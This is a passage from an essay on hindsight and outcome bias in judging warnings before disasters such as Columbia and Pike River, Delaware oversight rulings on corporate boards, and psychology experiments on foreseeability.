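The warnings at Texas City built up over three years, but NASA's engineers had only about two weeks to raise theirs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces their concern almost hour by hour. On January 17, 2003, the day after launch, engineers reviewing film saw a large piece of foam strike the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale, who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request images from the military, agreed to look into it.

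That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, managers decided that it posed no safety problem and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. On Sunday Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, emailed a manager to ask whether anyone was arranging for the crew to inspect the wing, but he never received an answer.

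Mission managers discussed the foam on Tuesday, January 21, after dealing with the shuttle's weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, thought the strike hardly mattered while Columbia was in orbit, since "there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in NASA's earlier reasoning about foam, because a flaw in it could delay the next launch.

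Two more requests for pictures followed that day. A contractor's manager asked a NASA official what it would take to get them, and Rocha asked his managers to seek help from outside the agency. On Wednesday, ten days before Columbia broke up on February 1, Ham asked colleagues who needed the pictures. She found nobody with a formal requirement, and NASA withdrew the request that Hale had passed to the Defense Department. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command.

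This case comes closest of the three to a warning that somebody stopped. Ham gave a reason, but it did not address what the engineers wanted to find out, which was how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Nobody could say what was possible until they knew that. A manager could also have ordered a photograph of the wing without believing it was broken.

Still, the managers had reason to think the wing was sound. Foam had hit shuttles before, and all of them had come home. According to a NASA log entry from that Tuesday, a piece measuring 26 by 10 inches had damaged one tile and a fifth of the next on an earlier flight.

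The engineers were not predicting a disaster either. Over the weekend one of them had used a program called Crater to estimate how far the foam would have penetrated the heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the program usually overestimated damage. But its designers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam measured about 1,200. The engineers also judged that foam would not break through the panels on the front edge of the wing, where it had actually made a hole. Nobody fully explained these uncertainties to Ham's team. If she had asked the engineers that week whether Columbia was safe, they might well have told her that it probably was.

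The board found, as Spaceflight Now reproduces it, that the information available during the mission was "adequate to determine its effect" on the tiles and the panels. That is hard to accept, because the engineers had asked for pictures precisely because they could not determine the effect. The board's complaint about the requests is stronger without this finding, since photographs are most useful when people cannot work out the damage from the information they already have.

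### Pike River

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and killed 29 men. Methane occurs naturally in coal. According to the *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, it ignites easily and can explode when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air.

Workers and underground supervisors, called deputies, had been reporting too much gas for months. According to a passage of the commission's report quoted in Mining Monthly, there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the last 48 days and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels. The reports averaged one a day and continued until the morning of the explosion, but the commission wrote that "the warnings were not heeded."

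The workers were also reporting many other safety problems, so a manager could have fallen behind with the paperwork, but he would have needed little judgment to decide which reports to read first. A reading of 5% methane means the same thing whether it arrives alone or with a hundred other complaints, and the danger of gas in coal mines was well known by 2010.

According to Fastmarkets' *Pike River tragedy caused by poor management*, the commission found that executives had not properly assessed the risks the miners faced, and it faulted the company's directors for not testing what managers told them. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reports the commission's findings that both groups "paid insufficient attention to health and safety" and that mining "should have stopped until the risks could be properly managed".

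The case against the directors does not depend on whether a gas report reached the boardroom. They were responsible for a new coal mine, and any of them could have asked how often methane had passed 5% in the past month. An honest answer in early November would have alarmed even someone who knew nothing else about mining.

Critics of hindsight have a weaker case here, although they can point out that methane repeatedly reached explosive levels without exploding, which may have reassured the managers. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy also could not establish what ignited the gas. Its list of possibilities includes electrical arcing, an overheated diesel engine and contraband taken underground. Nobody could have predicted the source of ignition, but the managers did not need to know it to get the miners out. Booth could argue that the oil industry had never expected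 an explosion like the one at Buncefield, but no coal company could say the same about a methane explosion.

### Did the inquiries choose these features afterwards?

Inquiries can answer the charge of hindsight by pointing to features of a warning that people could have seen on the day it arrived. One such feature is the breach of a limit set beforehand. At the Pike River coal mine, the limit was the concentration at which methane becomes explosive in air. At NASA, contractors first classed the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience. NASA's procedures then called for a formal team under the shuttle program's managers. Instead, the engineers worked in an informal group with no clear authority, while managers began to describe the strike as similar to earlier ones.

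Repetition is more ambiguous. When workers report the same problem twenty times and nothing bad happens, that is some evidence that the danger is smaller than they fear, but much better evidence that nobody is fixing the problem. Executives who read the same finding in three consecutive audits learn that their managers haven't dealt with it, even if they learn little about when the plant will explode.

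A specific request helps investigators because somebody has to grant, refuse or ignore it. The 2002 study of Texas City recommended $235 million in extra maintenance spending, and NASA's engineers asked for photographs of one wing. Investigators can look for the reason behind a refusal and compare it with what the person knew at the time. BP's executives relied on the injury rate, and Ham thought nothing could be done. Pike River's managers seem to have given no reason, so anyone defending them has very little to reconstruct.

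Dekker and Booth could reply that investigators who have the file on a fatal accident will always find something in it that looks like a breached limit or an ignored request. Dien and colleagues nearly concede this. They tell investigators that whatever people failed to appreciate at the time has to "make sense" once the accident has happened, and then warn them against hindsight bias. They suggest that several teams investigate a major accident separately and compare their results. This might expose one team's prejudices, but every team would still know the outcome.

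The Columbia report shows where the reply is right. Besides the three requests for pictures, the board counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. One was that nobody asked an astronaut, David Brown, whether he had more film of the fuel tank falling away after launch. Few people would have seen this as an opportunity before the accident, and a search through the records of any safe flight would probably find several like it. The unanswered email from Rocha, the chief engineer for heat protection, is different because he was waiting for an answer at the time.

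The Pike River commission chose which 48 days to count, and a different period might have given a lower rate. A lower rate would hardly matter, since even a few reports of explosive gas would have required a response.

The other refineries in the BP panel's review offer a fairer test. At Toledo, Ohio, auditors found 44 pressure safety valves overdue for testing in 2001 and 54 when they returned in 2004. At Whiting, Indiana, in 2003, tests were overdue on 100 relief valves and 534 parts of critical alarms. Auditors put these findings in their most serious category, and they had found overdue valves at both refineries before. So two refineries that did not have an explosion like the one in Texas City also had breached limits and repeated findings. Anyone who treated these features as signs of imminent disaster would have been wrong about both, though Toledo's managers still owed the auditors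 an explanation for the 54 overdue valves.

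## The view that boards should be judged on their reporting channels

Toledo's managers could have counted their overdue valves on any working day, and BP's directors could just as easily have checked whether such counts ever reached them. Many lawyers and judges start by asking whether the board had a working way to hear about serious dangers before anything went wrong, rather than whether a director should have understood a particular memo. Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, told a symposium in September 2025 that directors' duty of care "is not about results; it is about process".

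Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what duties directors owe. After a disaster, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They first have to persuade a judge that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue. At that stage the judge mostly takes the shareholders' factual claims as true. Most of the rulings below come from this stage, so they settle only whether a suit could go ahead.

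### Caremark and Stone

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them also referred patients to it. US law forbids paying for referrals of patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programs. In 1994 a grand jury charged that Caremark had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid governments and insurers about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors and settled for little more than a new compliance committee.

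Allen (1996) approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* because he thought the shareholders had almost no case. Caremark's lawyers had reviewed its rules on doctors' contracts roughly every year, and an outside auditor had found no material weaknesses in its controls. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no grounds for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage". Allen also held that such directors must still try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them timely information. He let the board decide how detailed the system should be, and thought only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable.

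He also guarded against outcome bias, though he did not use the term. He did not treat the size of Caremark's losses, or the directors' failure to predict them, as evidence of a breach. He thought directors should not be liable for a decision they reached rationally or in good faith, even if a judge later considers it "stupid" or "egregious". He reasoned that judges are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions and that a harsher rule would discourage capable people from joining boards.

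The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders had sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank whose employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the bank had a compliance system, and the employees' failures did not show bad faith by the board. It also classed a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

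### Two ways to breach the duty

Directors can breach the oversight duty if they "completely" fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but "consciously" fail to monitor it, ignoring its reports, in the words of the court quoted by the law firm Troutman. The National Law Review calls these the "information systems" and "red flag" theories.

The Citigroup case of 2009 was about red flags that shareholders cited after the bank lost heavily on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the red flags were mostly public news. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman saw signs of a housing bubble. A year later a big subprime lender closed all 229 of its retail offices, and in August 2007 two Bear Stearns hedge funds declared bankruptcy.

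The court dismissed the oversight claims. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) quotes the judge, William Chandler, who thought the shareholders were attacking decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly". Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) reports his view that the oversight duty does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future.

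Chandler was surely right about Krugman's column. The shareholders' lawyers drew up their list after the crash, and one drawn up in 2005 would also have included economists who expected house prices to keep rising. By late August 2007 the news was much less mixed, so the hindsight defense is weaker for a director who still had no questions. The ruling also relies on a distinction between illegal conduct and business risk. As Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* explains, directors have to watch for illegal conduct, but without bad faith they are not liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks.

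*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the lack of a system for reporting food safety problems to the board. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. According to VanHofwegen's paper *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak that supposedly never reached the board. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* lists the shareholders' other allegations: that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular meetings for the subject, and did not require managers to report on it.

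Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations, had sanitation manuals and paid outsiders to test and audit its plants. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* adds that managers briefed the board on operations. According to Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the first judge dismissed the suit because he thought the shareholders were really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's statement that following regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety".

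This criticism depends little on hindsight. Blue Bell's directors did not need to know which plant would have listeria to see that an ice-cream company's board should hear about contamination. Anyone who read the minutes in 2013 could have noticed that food safety was missing. A red-flag claim is much more vulnerable to hindsight bias, because a judge has to decide what a particular message meant to the people who received it. Investigators had the same difficulty with the plant manager's email about the pump.

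The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, the first oversight claim of its kind to do so. In Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), Paul Kruse, who ran the company during the outbreak, describes regular reviews of inspection reports and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. Two days later, the vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive had stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If that is true, monthly meetings would not have helped much, because the board would have depended on the chief executive to tell it what he had done.

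Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written a week after the trial ended and before any ruling, described a win for the directors as highly probable. It also reported that the testimony about Blue Bell's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

### Boeing's second lawsuit

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the company's directors. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the suit go ahead on the reasoning of *Marchand*. The parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again.

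Zurn (2026) dismissed the second suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and safety had come up at every board meeting. The shareholders could hardly argue that Boeing had no reporting system, so they relied on the information it had brought to the board. Their complaint covered seven topics, including inexperienced workers, a supplier's defects, debris left in aircraft, repairs to faulty work, and poor recordkeeping.

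The NTSB found that workers had opened the door plug to repair a supplier's rivets, did not put back its four bolts, and did not record opening it. In 2023, three of the seven topics were long-running problems at a huge manufacturer, and managers presented plans for dealing with them. They look like a forecast to anyone who knows the NTSB's findings. Zurn held that none of the reports had alerted the directors to continuing violations of law or to a risk of serious harm to the company that required them to act. She wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

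Under the interpretation in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or approaching damage to the company, directors must have consciously ignored it, and it must relate closely to the harm that followed. This test is demanding for a good reason, because directors would be wise to ask for fewer reports if any bad one could later count against them. Boeing's lawyers said that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The court had a similar worry, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*, that the "volume and depth" of Boeing's reporting would become evidence of disloyalty.

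The reports are less reassuring than the verdict. In June 2023 managers told the safety committee that the rate of repairs to faulty work had risen since 2022. In December, about a month before the blowout, they reported that employees had used Speak Up, Boeing's channel for safety concerns, less often than the year before. That could mean employees had fewer concerns, or that they had stopped expecting anyone to listen. A director could have asked which was true without knowing about door plugs.

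Shareholders can still win early rulings over red flags. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court of Chancery let a suit over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*, apparently about the same ruling, reports that the board had allegedly received such complaints repeatedly and taken no meaningful steps. The court added that "nominal" efforts would not be enough. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, reports that the court had also refused to dismiss oversight claims in a case about the company Teligent in September 2025.

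A board learns something much more definite from several reports of the same assaults than from a report of a slightly higher repair rate. Judges who distinguish between the two are relying on more than the outcome.

### Organizations that look for bad news

Courts ask little more than whether directors tried to set up a reporting channel. What a good channel looks like is a question for researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley began observing aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two organizational psychologists, drew on this work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They found that people in such organizations treat small failures as evidence about the whole system, distrust simple explanations and stay close to daily operations.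 They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in a crisis they let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

Their best-known example comes from the carrier Carl Vinson. A seaman lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, and reported the loss. His superiors sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day they commended him at a ceremony on deck.

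Most companies would have been annoyed with the man who admitted his mistake. The ceremony showed everyone else on board that admitting a mistake was safe, and it probably encouraged reporting more than another reporting form would have. BP's board committee, by comparison, mostly read summaries from head office.

Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011) explain in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they expect, so managers who believe their plant is safe will keep finding signs that it is. They recommend that organizations work against this tendency continuously.

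However, this research is also flawed, because researchers picked these organizations for having few accidents, just as inquiries pick companies that have had an accident. It is hard to tell how much praising people for admitting mistakes helps without knowing how many accident-prone companies do it too. The navy also did not have to explain the lost flying time to shareholders.

### Judging a safety culture after the accident

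If good reporting depends on habits like these, investigators might want to find out whether a company had them. Investigators often call such habits a company's safety culture, and Strauch (2015), who worked at the NTSB, argues in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* that they should not try to measure it directly.

He points out that researchers have no agreed definition of safety culture and mostly measure it with questionnaires. After an accident, employees are shaken and may be worried about blame, so their answers are a poor guide to what they thought the month before. Watching people at work gives better results but takes too long. One researcher who did it spent two years working part-time at a grain company. The evidence that a good culture leads to fewer major accidents is also only suggestive, since most studies have looked at ordinary workplace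 injuries.

Strauch describes a study of an offshore drilling platform by the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen, which used questionnaires from before and after an accident there. The earlier answers did not reveal the problems found later. Workers had said that they followed procedures and reported incidents, but they turned out to do so much less than they had claimed. Antonsen suspected that complacency had kept them from seeing the problems. But the workers who answered the second questionnaire knew about the accident, so hindsight bias may explain some of the difference.

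Strauch would rather have investigators look at what a company did. They should identify specific decisions, check that these came from the organization and not from one person's quirks, and ask whether the accident would have happened without those decisions. They should also ask whether managers acted against information they had or against something self-evident.

His main example is a June 2009 crash on the Washington subway, when a train hit a stopped one and killed nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train. Tests had shown the circuit failing six months before the crash. Staff replaced parts of it two months before the crash and worked on it again six days before, but it stayed unreliable each time. Managers did not slow the trains on that stretch. The reporting channel worked in the sense that track circuit alarms reached the control center, but officials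 had already classed such alarms as needing no specific response.

Dekker would object that information can be available without anyone noticing what it means. That objection is weak here, because staff had repaired the circuit and then found the same fault again. It is stronger for Strauch's other example, the FBI's failure to catch Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for the Soviet Union. A colleague found thousands of dollars in cash in Hanssen's bedroom and reported it, but nobody followed up. The cash looks damning now, but Strauch does not say how many similar reports the FBI received about other agents, or how many of those agents were innocent.

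### Channels that carry nothing

The most obvious weakness of judging boards by their channels is that a company can have a channel that does no good, as with the subway's alarms. In 2016 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit against General Motors' directors. The company had a system for reporting defects, but for five years the system had failed to alert the directors to deadly faults in ignition switches. Strauch describes a shipping company that exceeded its legal safety requirements and did well in audits before one of its ships hit a highway bridge.

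Defenders of the legal test can reply that it was never supposed to identify good boards. Allen wanted liability to be rare, so a director who avoids it has only met a low standard. A board that wants to prevent accidents can go further by asking when its reporting channel last brought bad news and what changed as a result. It can also test the channel. Boeing's managers told the board that, as one measure against debris, they deliberately left objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors found them. Directors could do something similar by choosing a serious problem they already know about and seeing how long it takes to appear in their board papers.

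Hindsight is harder to deal with, because a judge who knows about the deaths may think the channel was worse than it was. Both courts in *Marchand* knew that three people had died and read the same complaint, but one saw a system that had worked badly and the other saw no board-level system. Almost any failure to pass on a warning can be called a missing channel if the danger is defined narrowly enough. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that accidents usually reveal many weaknesses that already existed, so a judge who looks for one will probably find it.

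The death toll may also have influenced the outcomes of the two Boeing suits. The suit that followed 346 deaths went ahead, and the one that followed a blowout in which nobody died did not. The board had far better reporting arrangements the second time, which is enough to explain the difference. The General Motors case counts against the death toll having an influence, since people had died and the directors still won, but three cases are too few to settle the question.

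Judges can limit hindsight bias by asking about broad dangers that the company itself would have named before the accident, such as contaminated food at an ice-cream maker or methane at a coal mine. A fairer test would be to collect board minutes from twenty food companies, only some of which had poisoned customers, remove the names, and ask experienced judges which boards had a working channel for food safety reports. If the judges criticized the boards of the safe companies just as often, Blue Bell's lack of a food safety committee would still be a fault, but it would explain much less about why three people died.

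## How much knowing the outcome changes judgments of foreseeability

Since the 1970s psychologists have run simpler versions of that test, using short stories instead of board minutes. They give some people a story with its ending and others the same story without it, then compare the two groups' estimates of how likely that ending was. Most findings that leaders should have acted would hold up if knowing the outcome changed these estimates by only a few percentage points, but many would be in doubt if it could make a remote possibility look obvious.

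### Fischhoff's invented endings

In *Hindsight bias*, an account of his early work, Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his doctoral research. He used four stories, one about the war between the British and the Gurkhas, one about a near-riot in Atlanta, and two about psychotherapy patients. Each story had four possible endings. One group of Israeli students read the story alone, while four more groups each read it with a different ending presented as true, so three of those four read a false ending. Fischhoff asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the story.

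In all 24 of his comparisons, the students who had heard an ending gave it a higher probability than the students who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The largest, 23.4 points, was for a British victory over the Gurkhas, and the smallest was 3.6 points. Only about 2% of the students who had heard an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

Fischhoff also calculated that telling students an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. The concern that the manager of the invented chemical plant dismissed had a 1-in-85 chance of being real. Doubling those odds would make the chance about 1 in 43, which still wouldn't make it an obvious warning. However, the increase was larger for endings that had seemed less likely. The least likely ending in his stories started at about 6%, so his data can't show how much learning of an explosion would inflate the odds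 people gave to a concern that started far below that.

Some of the increase could be sensible, since a student who knows little about colonial wars learns something about them from a British victory. To rule out this explanation, Fischhoff told 80 other students an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without it. He asked students in another class of 94 to guess how people who had not heard the ending had answered. Students who knew an ending still gave it too high a probability, by an average of 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second. Learning from the ending can't justify these errors, because the students had to judge only how someone who hadn't heard it would answer. An investigator has much the same task when she asks what the plant manager could have understood from an email in March.

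### The drawbridge in Duluth

An investigator usually has to decide whether somebody was at fault, as well as estimate a probability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects that decision. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and make the river flood. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

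Twenty-five of the students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors in a lawsuit. The jurors learned that the city had hired nobody, and that in the bridge's first winter a barge had lodged under it and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it made the decision. Six of the 25 planners (24%) wanted to hire an operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring one.

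The experiment's design probably helped produce such a big difference. One witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%. A juror who started from that figure had to raise the estimate only slightly to pass 10%, which reversed the verdict. Hindsight would have changed far fewer verdicts if the evidence had pointed to a 1% or 60% chance of a flood. So the experiment is good evidence that hindsight can distort close calls, but a poor guide to how often it changes verdicts in general.

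The sample was also small, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 54 percentage points. A trial may also invite blame where a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that they gave the jurors no instructions about the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap. And 43% of the jurors sided with the city even though they knew about the flood.

### Doctors with good and bad luck

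Baron and Hershey's outcome bias study involving a heart operation had only 20 students. Each rated 15 medical decisions, including pairs that differed only in how the patient fared. On the seven-point scale, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many students remembered their first answer and repeated it, so Baron and Hershey may have underestimated the bias.

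*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version and so had no earlier answer to copy. The effect was considerably larger than in the original study. It also appeared among participants who said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision, as most investigators presumably would say too.

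Knowing the outcome also affects professionals' judgments. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney found that anesthesiologists who reviewed other doctors' cases were less likely to consider the care appropriate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. This study is closer to a real inquiry than most of these experiments because the reviewers were judging the kind of work they did themselves.

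Hindsight bias and outcome bias can also reinforce each other. In a 1996 study, people read about a therapist who did not warn the person a patient had talked of hurting. Readers who learned that the victim was seriously injured were more likely to call the therapist negligent and rated the attack as more foreseeable. If inquiries work the same way, the warnings before an accident that kills fifteen people will seem plainer than those before one that kills nobody, even when the files are identical.

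### The average effect is modest

Psychologists have pooled the experiments on hindsight bias twice. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, so knowing the outcome explains only about 3% of the variation in people's answers. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others. Kamin and Rachlinski's gap of 33 points is above the top of that range, which is another reason to treat Duluth as an unusually close case.

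Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and reported a Cohen's d of 0.39. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The 1991 review's figure is close, at about 0.35 on the same measure.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the outcome they had been told, have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although a small effect appeared when they combined all their comparisons.

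The last column of the table converts these results into the share of people in the lower-scoring group whose answers fall below the average of the higher-scoring group. This assumes that answers roughly follow a bell curve. If the outcome made no difference, the share would be 50%.

| Study | What it measured | Cohen's d | Share below the other group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seda and colleagues | Hindsight bias | 0.12 | 55% |
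| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Hindsight bias, 122 studies | about 0.35 | 64% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Hindsight bias, 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hindsight bias | 0.60 | 73% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Outcome bias | 0.77 to 1.1 | 78% to 86% |

FORRT lists a second failure to repeat Fischhoff's work, from 2024, but its title is so similar to the Brazilian paper's that the two may describe the same study. A single failure does not outweigh dozens of older experiments and a larger recent success, but it does suggest that the effect depends on the people and the stories, for reasons nobody has worked out. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment, on judgments about the future, with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

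Both reviews found especially large effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like accident files. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the therapist study and gives some reason to doubt that disasters produce the strongest hindsight bias. Outcome bias looks like the bigger problem, so investigators may be better at estimating what a manager could have foreseen than at deciding how harshly to judge her for it.

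A bias of this size could easily turn "perhaps she should have checked" into "she should have checked". It could not have produced the count of 54 overdue safety valves at the refinery, because the auditors made that count before anyone knew how things would turn out. But hindsight can influence which counts an investigator thinks worth mentioning. Even when Fischhoff told students to ignore the ending, their ratings of each fact's relevance shifted the same way as other students' ratings for 128 of 184 facts.

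### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias that psychologists had often lumped together. People may misremember what they predicted, come to believe that the event was bound to happen, or believe that they could have foreseen it themselves. Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for separating the three was still sparse, but the distinction is useful because each causes a different problem in an inquiry.

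Distorted memory mostly affects witnesses. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened, and underestimated those for the rest. A technician who tells investigators that he always expected a pump to fail may be sincere, but an email he wrote before the failure is better evidence of what he thought.

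People can have hindsight bias without believing they knew everything all along. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that participants were well aware afterwards that they had been uncertain before, and that their later judgments were quite accurate in some respects.

According to Roese and Vohs, the better the explanation people have for an event, the more they feel it was bound to happen. A surprising event can seem especially inevitable, but only once somebody has found a coherent explanation for it. This is awkward for investigators, whose job is to find one. After reading a well-written report on a plant explosion, people may be more convinced that managers should have seen it coming than they were when they knew only that the plant had exploded.

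People's judgments of what they could have foreseen depend partly on whether they might be blamed. Several studies found that people who had some control over a failure, such as a setback at work, tended to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tended to say they had known it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 election for Israeli prime minister, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. An inquiry should therefore expect executives to understate how foreseeable a disaster was and the public to overstate it, although people who complain about hindsight bias usually mention only the public.

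### When the outcome is evidence

People also learn from outcomes, and psychologists have trouble separating that learning from hindsight bias. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge can properly raise his estimate of their chances above 50%. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned the correct values for some objects remembered their earlier guesses as better than they were. These people also made better guesses about new objects, so their memories may have become less accurate partly because they had learned something.

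An accident can be strong evidence of how much danger existed beforehand. Suppose a plant's engineer puts the chance of an explosion at one in a million per year. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that he is badly wrong and that the real figure is one in a hundred. If the plant explodes within the year, the outsider should be more than 99.9% sure that the engineer was wrong, because an explosion was 10,000 times more likely under the higher figure. It would be a mistake to dismiss her new estimate as hindsight bias.

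*Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review article, argues that courts have never systematically considered when an outcome is useful evidence of this kind, and that they handle it in a "scattershot fashion". But much of the legal discussion, such as the Delaware rulings on directors, is about keeping hindsight out.

The explosion still does not show that the engineer was careless. That depends on whether he could have learned from the tests and records he had that his figure was too low. Roese and Vohs, like Booth, would let people use an outcome to decide what to do next, but not to judge someone who could not have known it.

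### From students to investigators

Dekker and other critics of inquiries rely on these experiments, but most participants were nothing like accident investigators. Many were students who read a page or two in under half an hour. An investigator may spend a year on one accident, with thousands of documents and the chance to question everyone involved. She could use this material and access to correct her first impression, or to build a more persuasive story around it. Kamin and Rachlinski also noted that nobody knew how group discussion affects the bias, and inquiries usually work in groups.

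It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. The 1991 review found less bias among people who were familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues defined expertise more strictly and found no such relationship.

In a 1981 study by the psychologist Hal Arkes and three colleagues, 75 physicians read about a bartender with a hot, swollen knee and estimated the chances of four possible diagnoses. Some first read which diagnosis was supposedly correct. This information made no real difference when the diagnosis was one of the two that other physicians already thought most likely. When it was one of the two unlikely ones, physicians who had read it were two to three times as likely to favor it as those who had not. Experts may judge ordinary failures fairly but misjudge rare ones, and most accidents that lead to big inquiries are rare.

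These findings cannot show that a particular inquiry reached the wrong conclusion. A 10-point shift among students in Jerusalem is very weak evidence about whether the investigators of the Columbia accident misjudged NASA's managers. Someone who wants to challenge the investigators has to point to a fact they gave too much weight, or to reassuring evidence they left out.

### What reduces the bias

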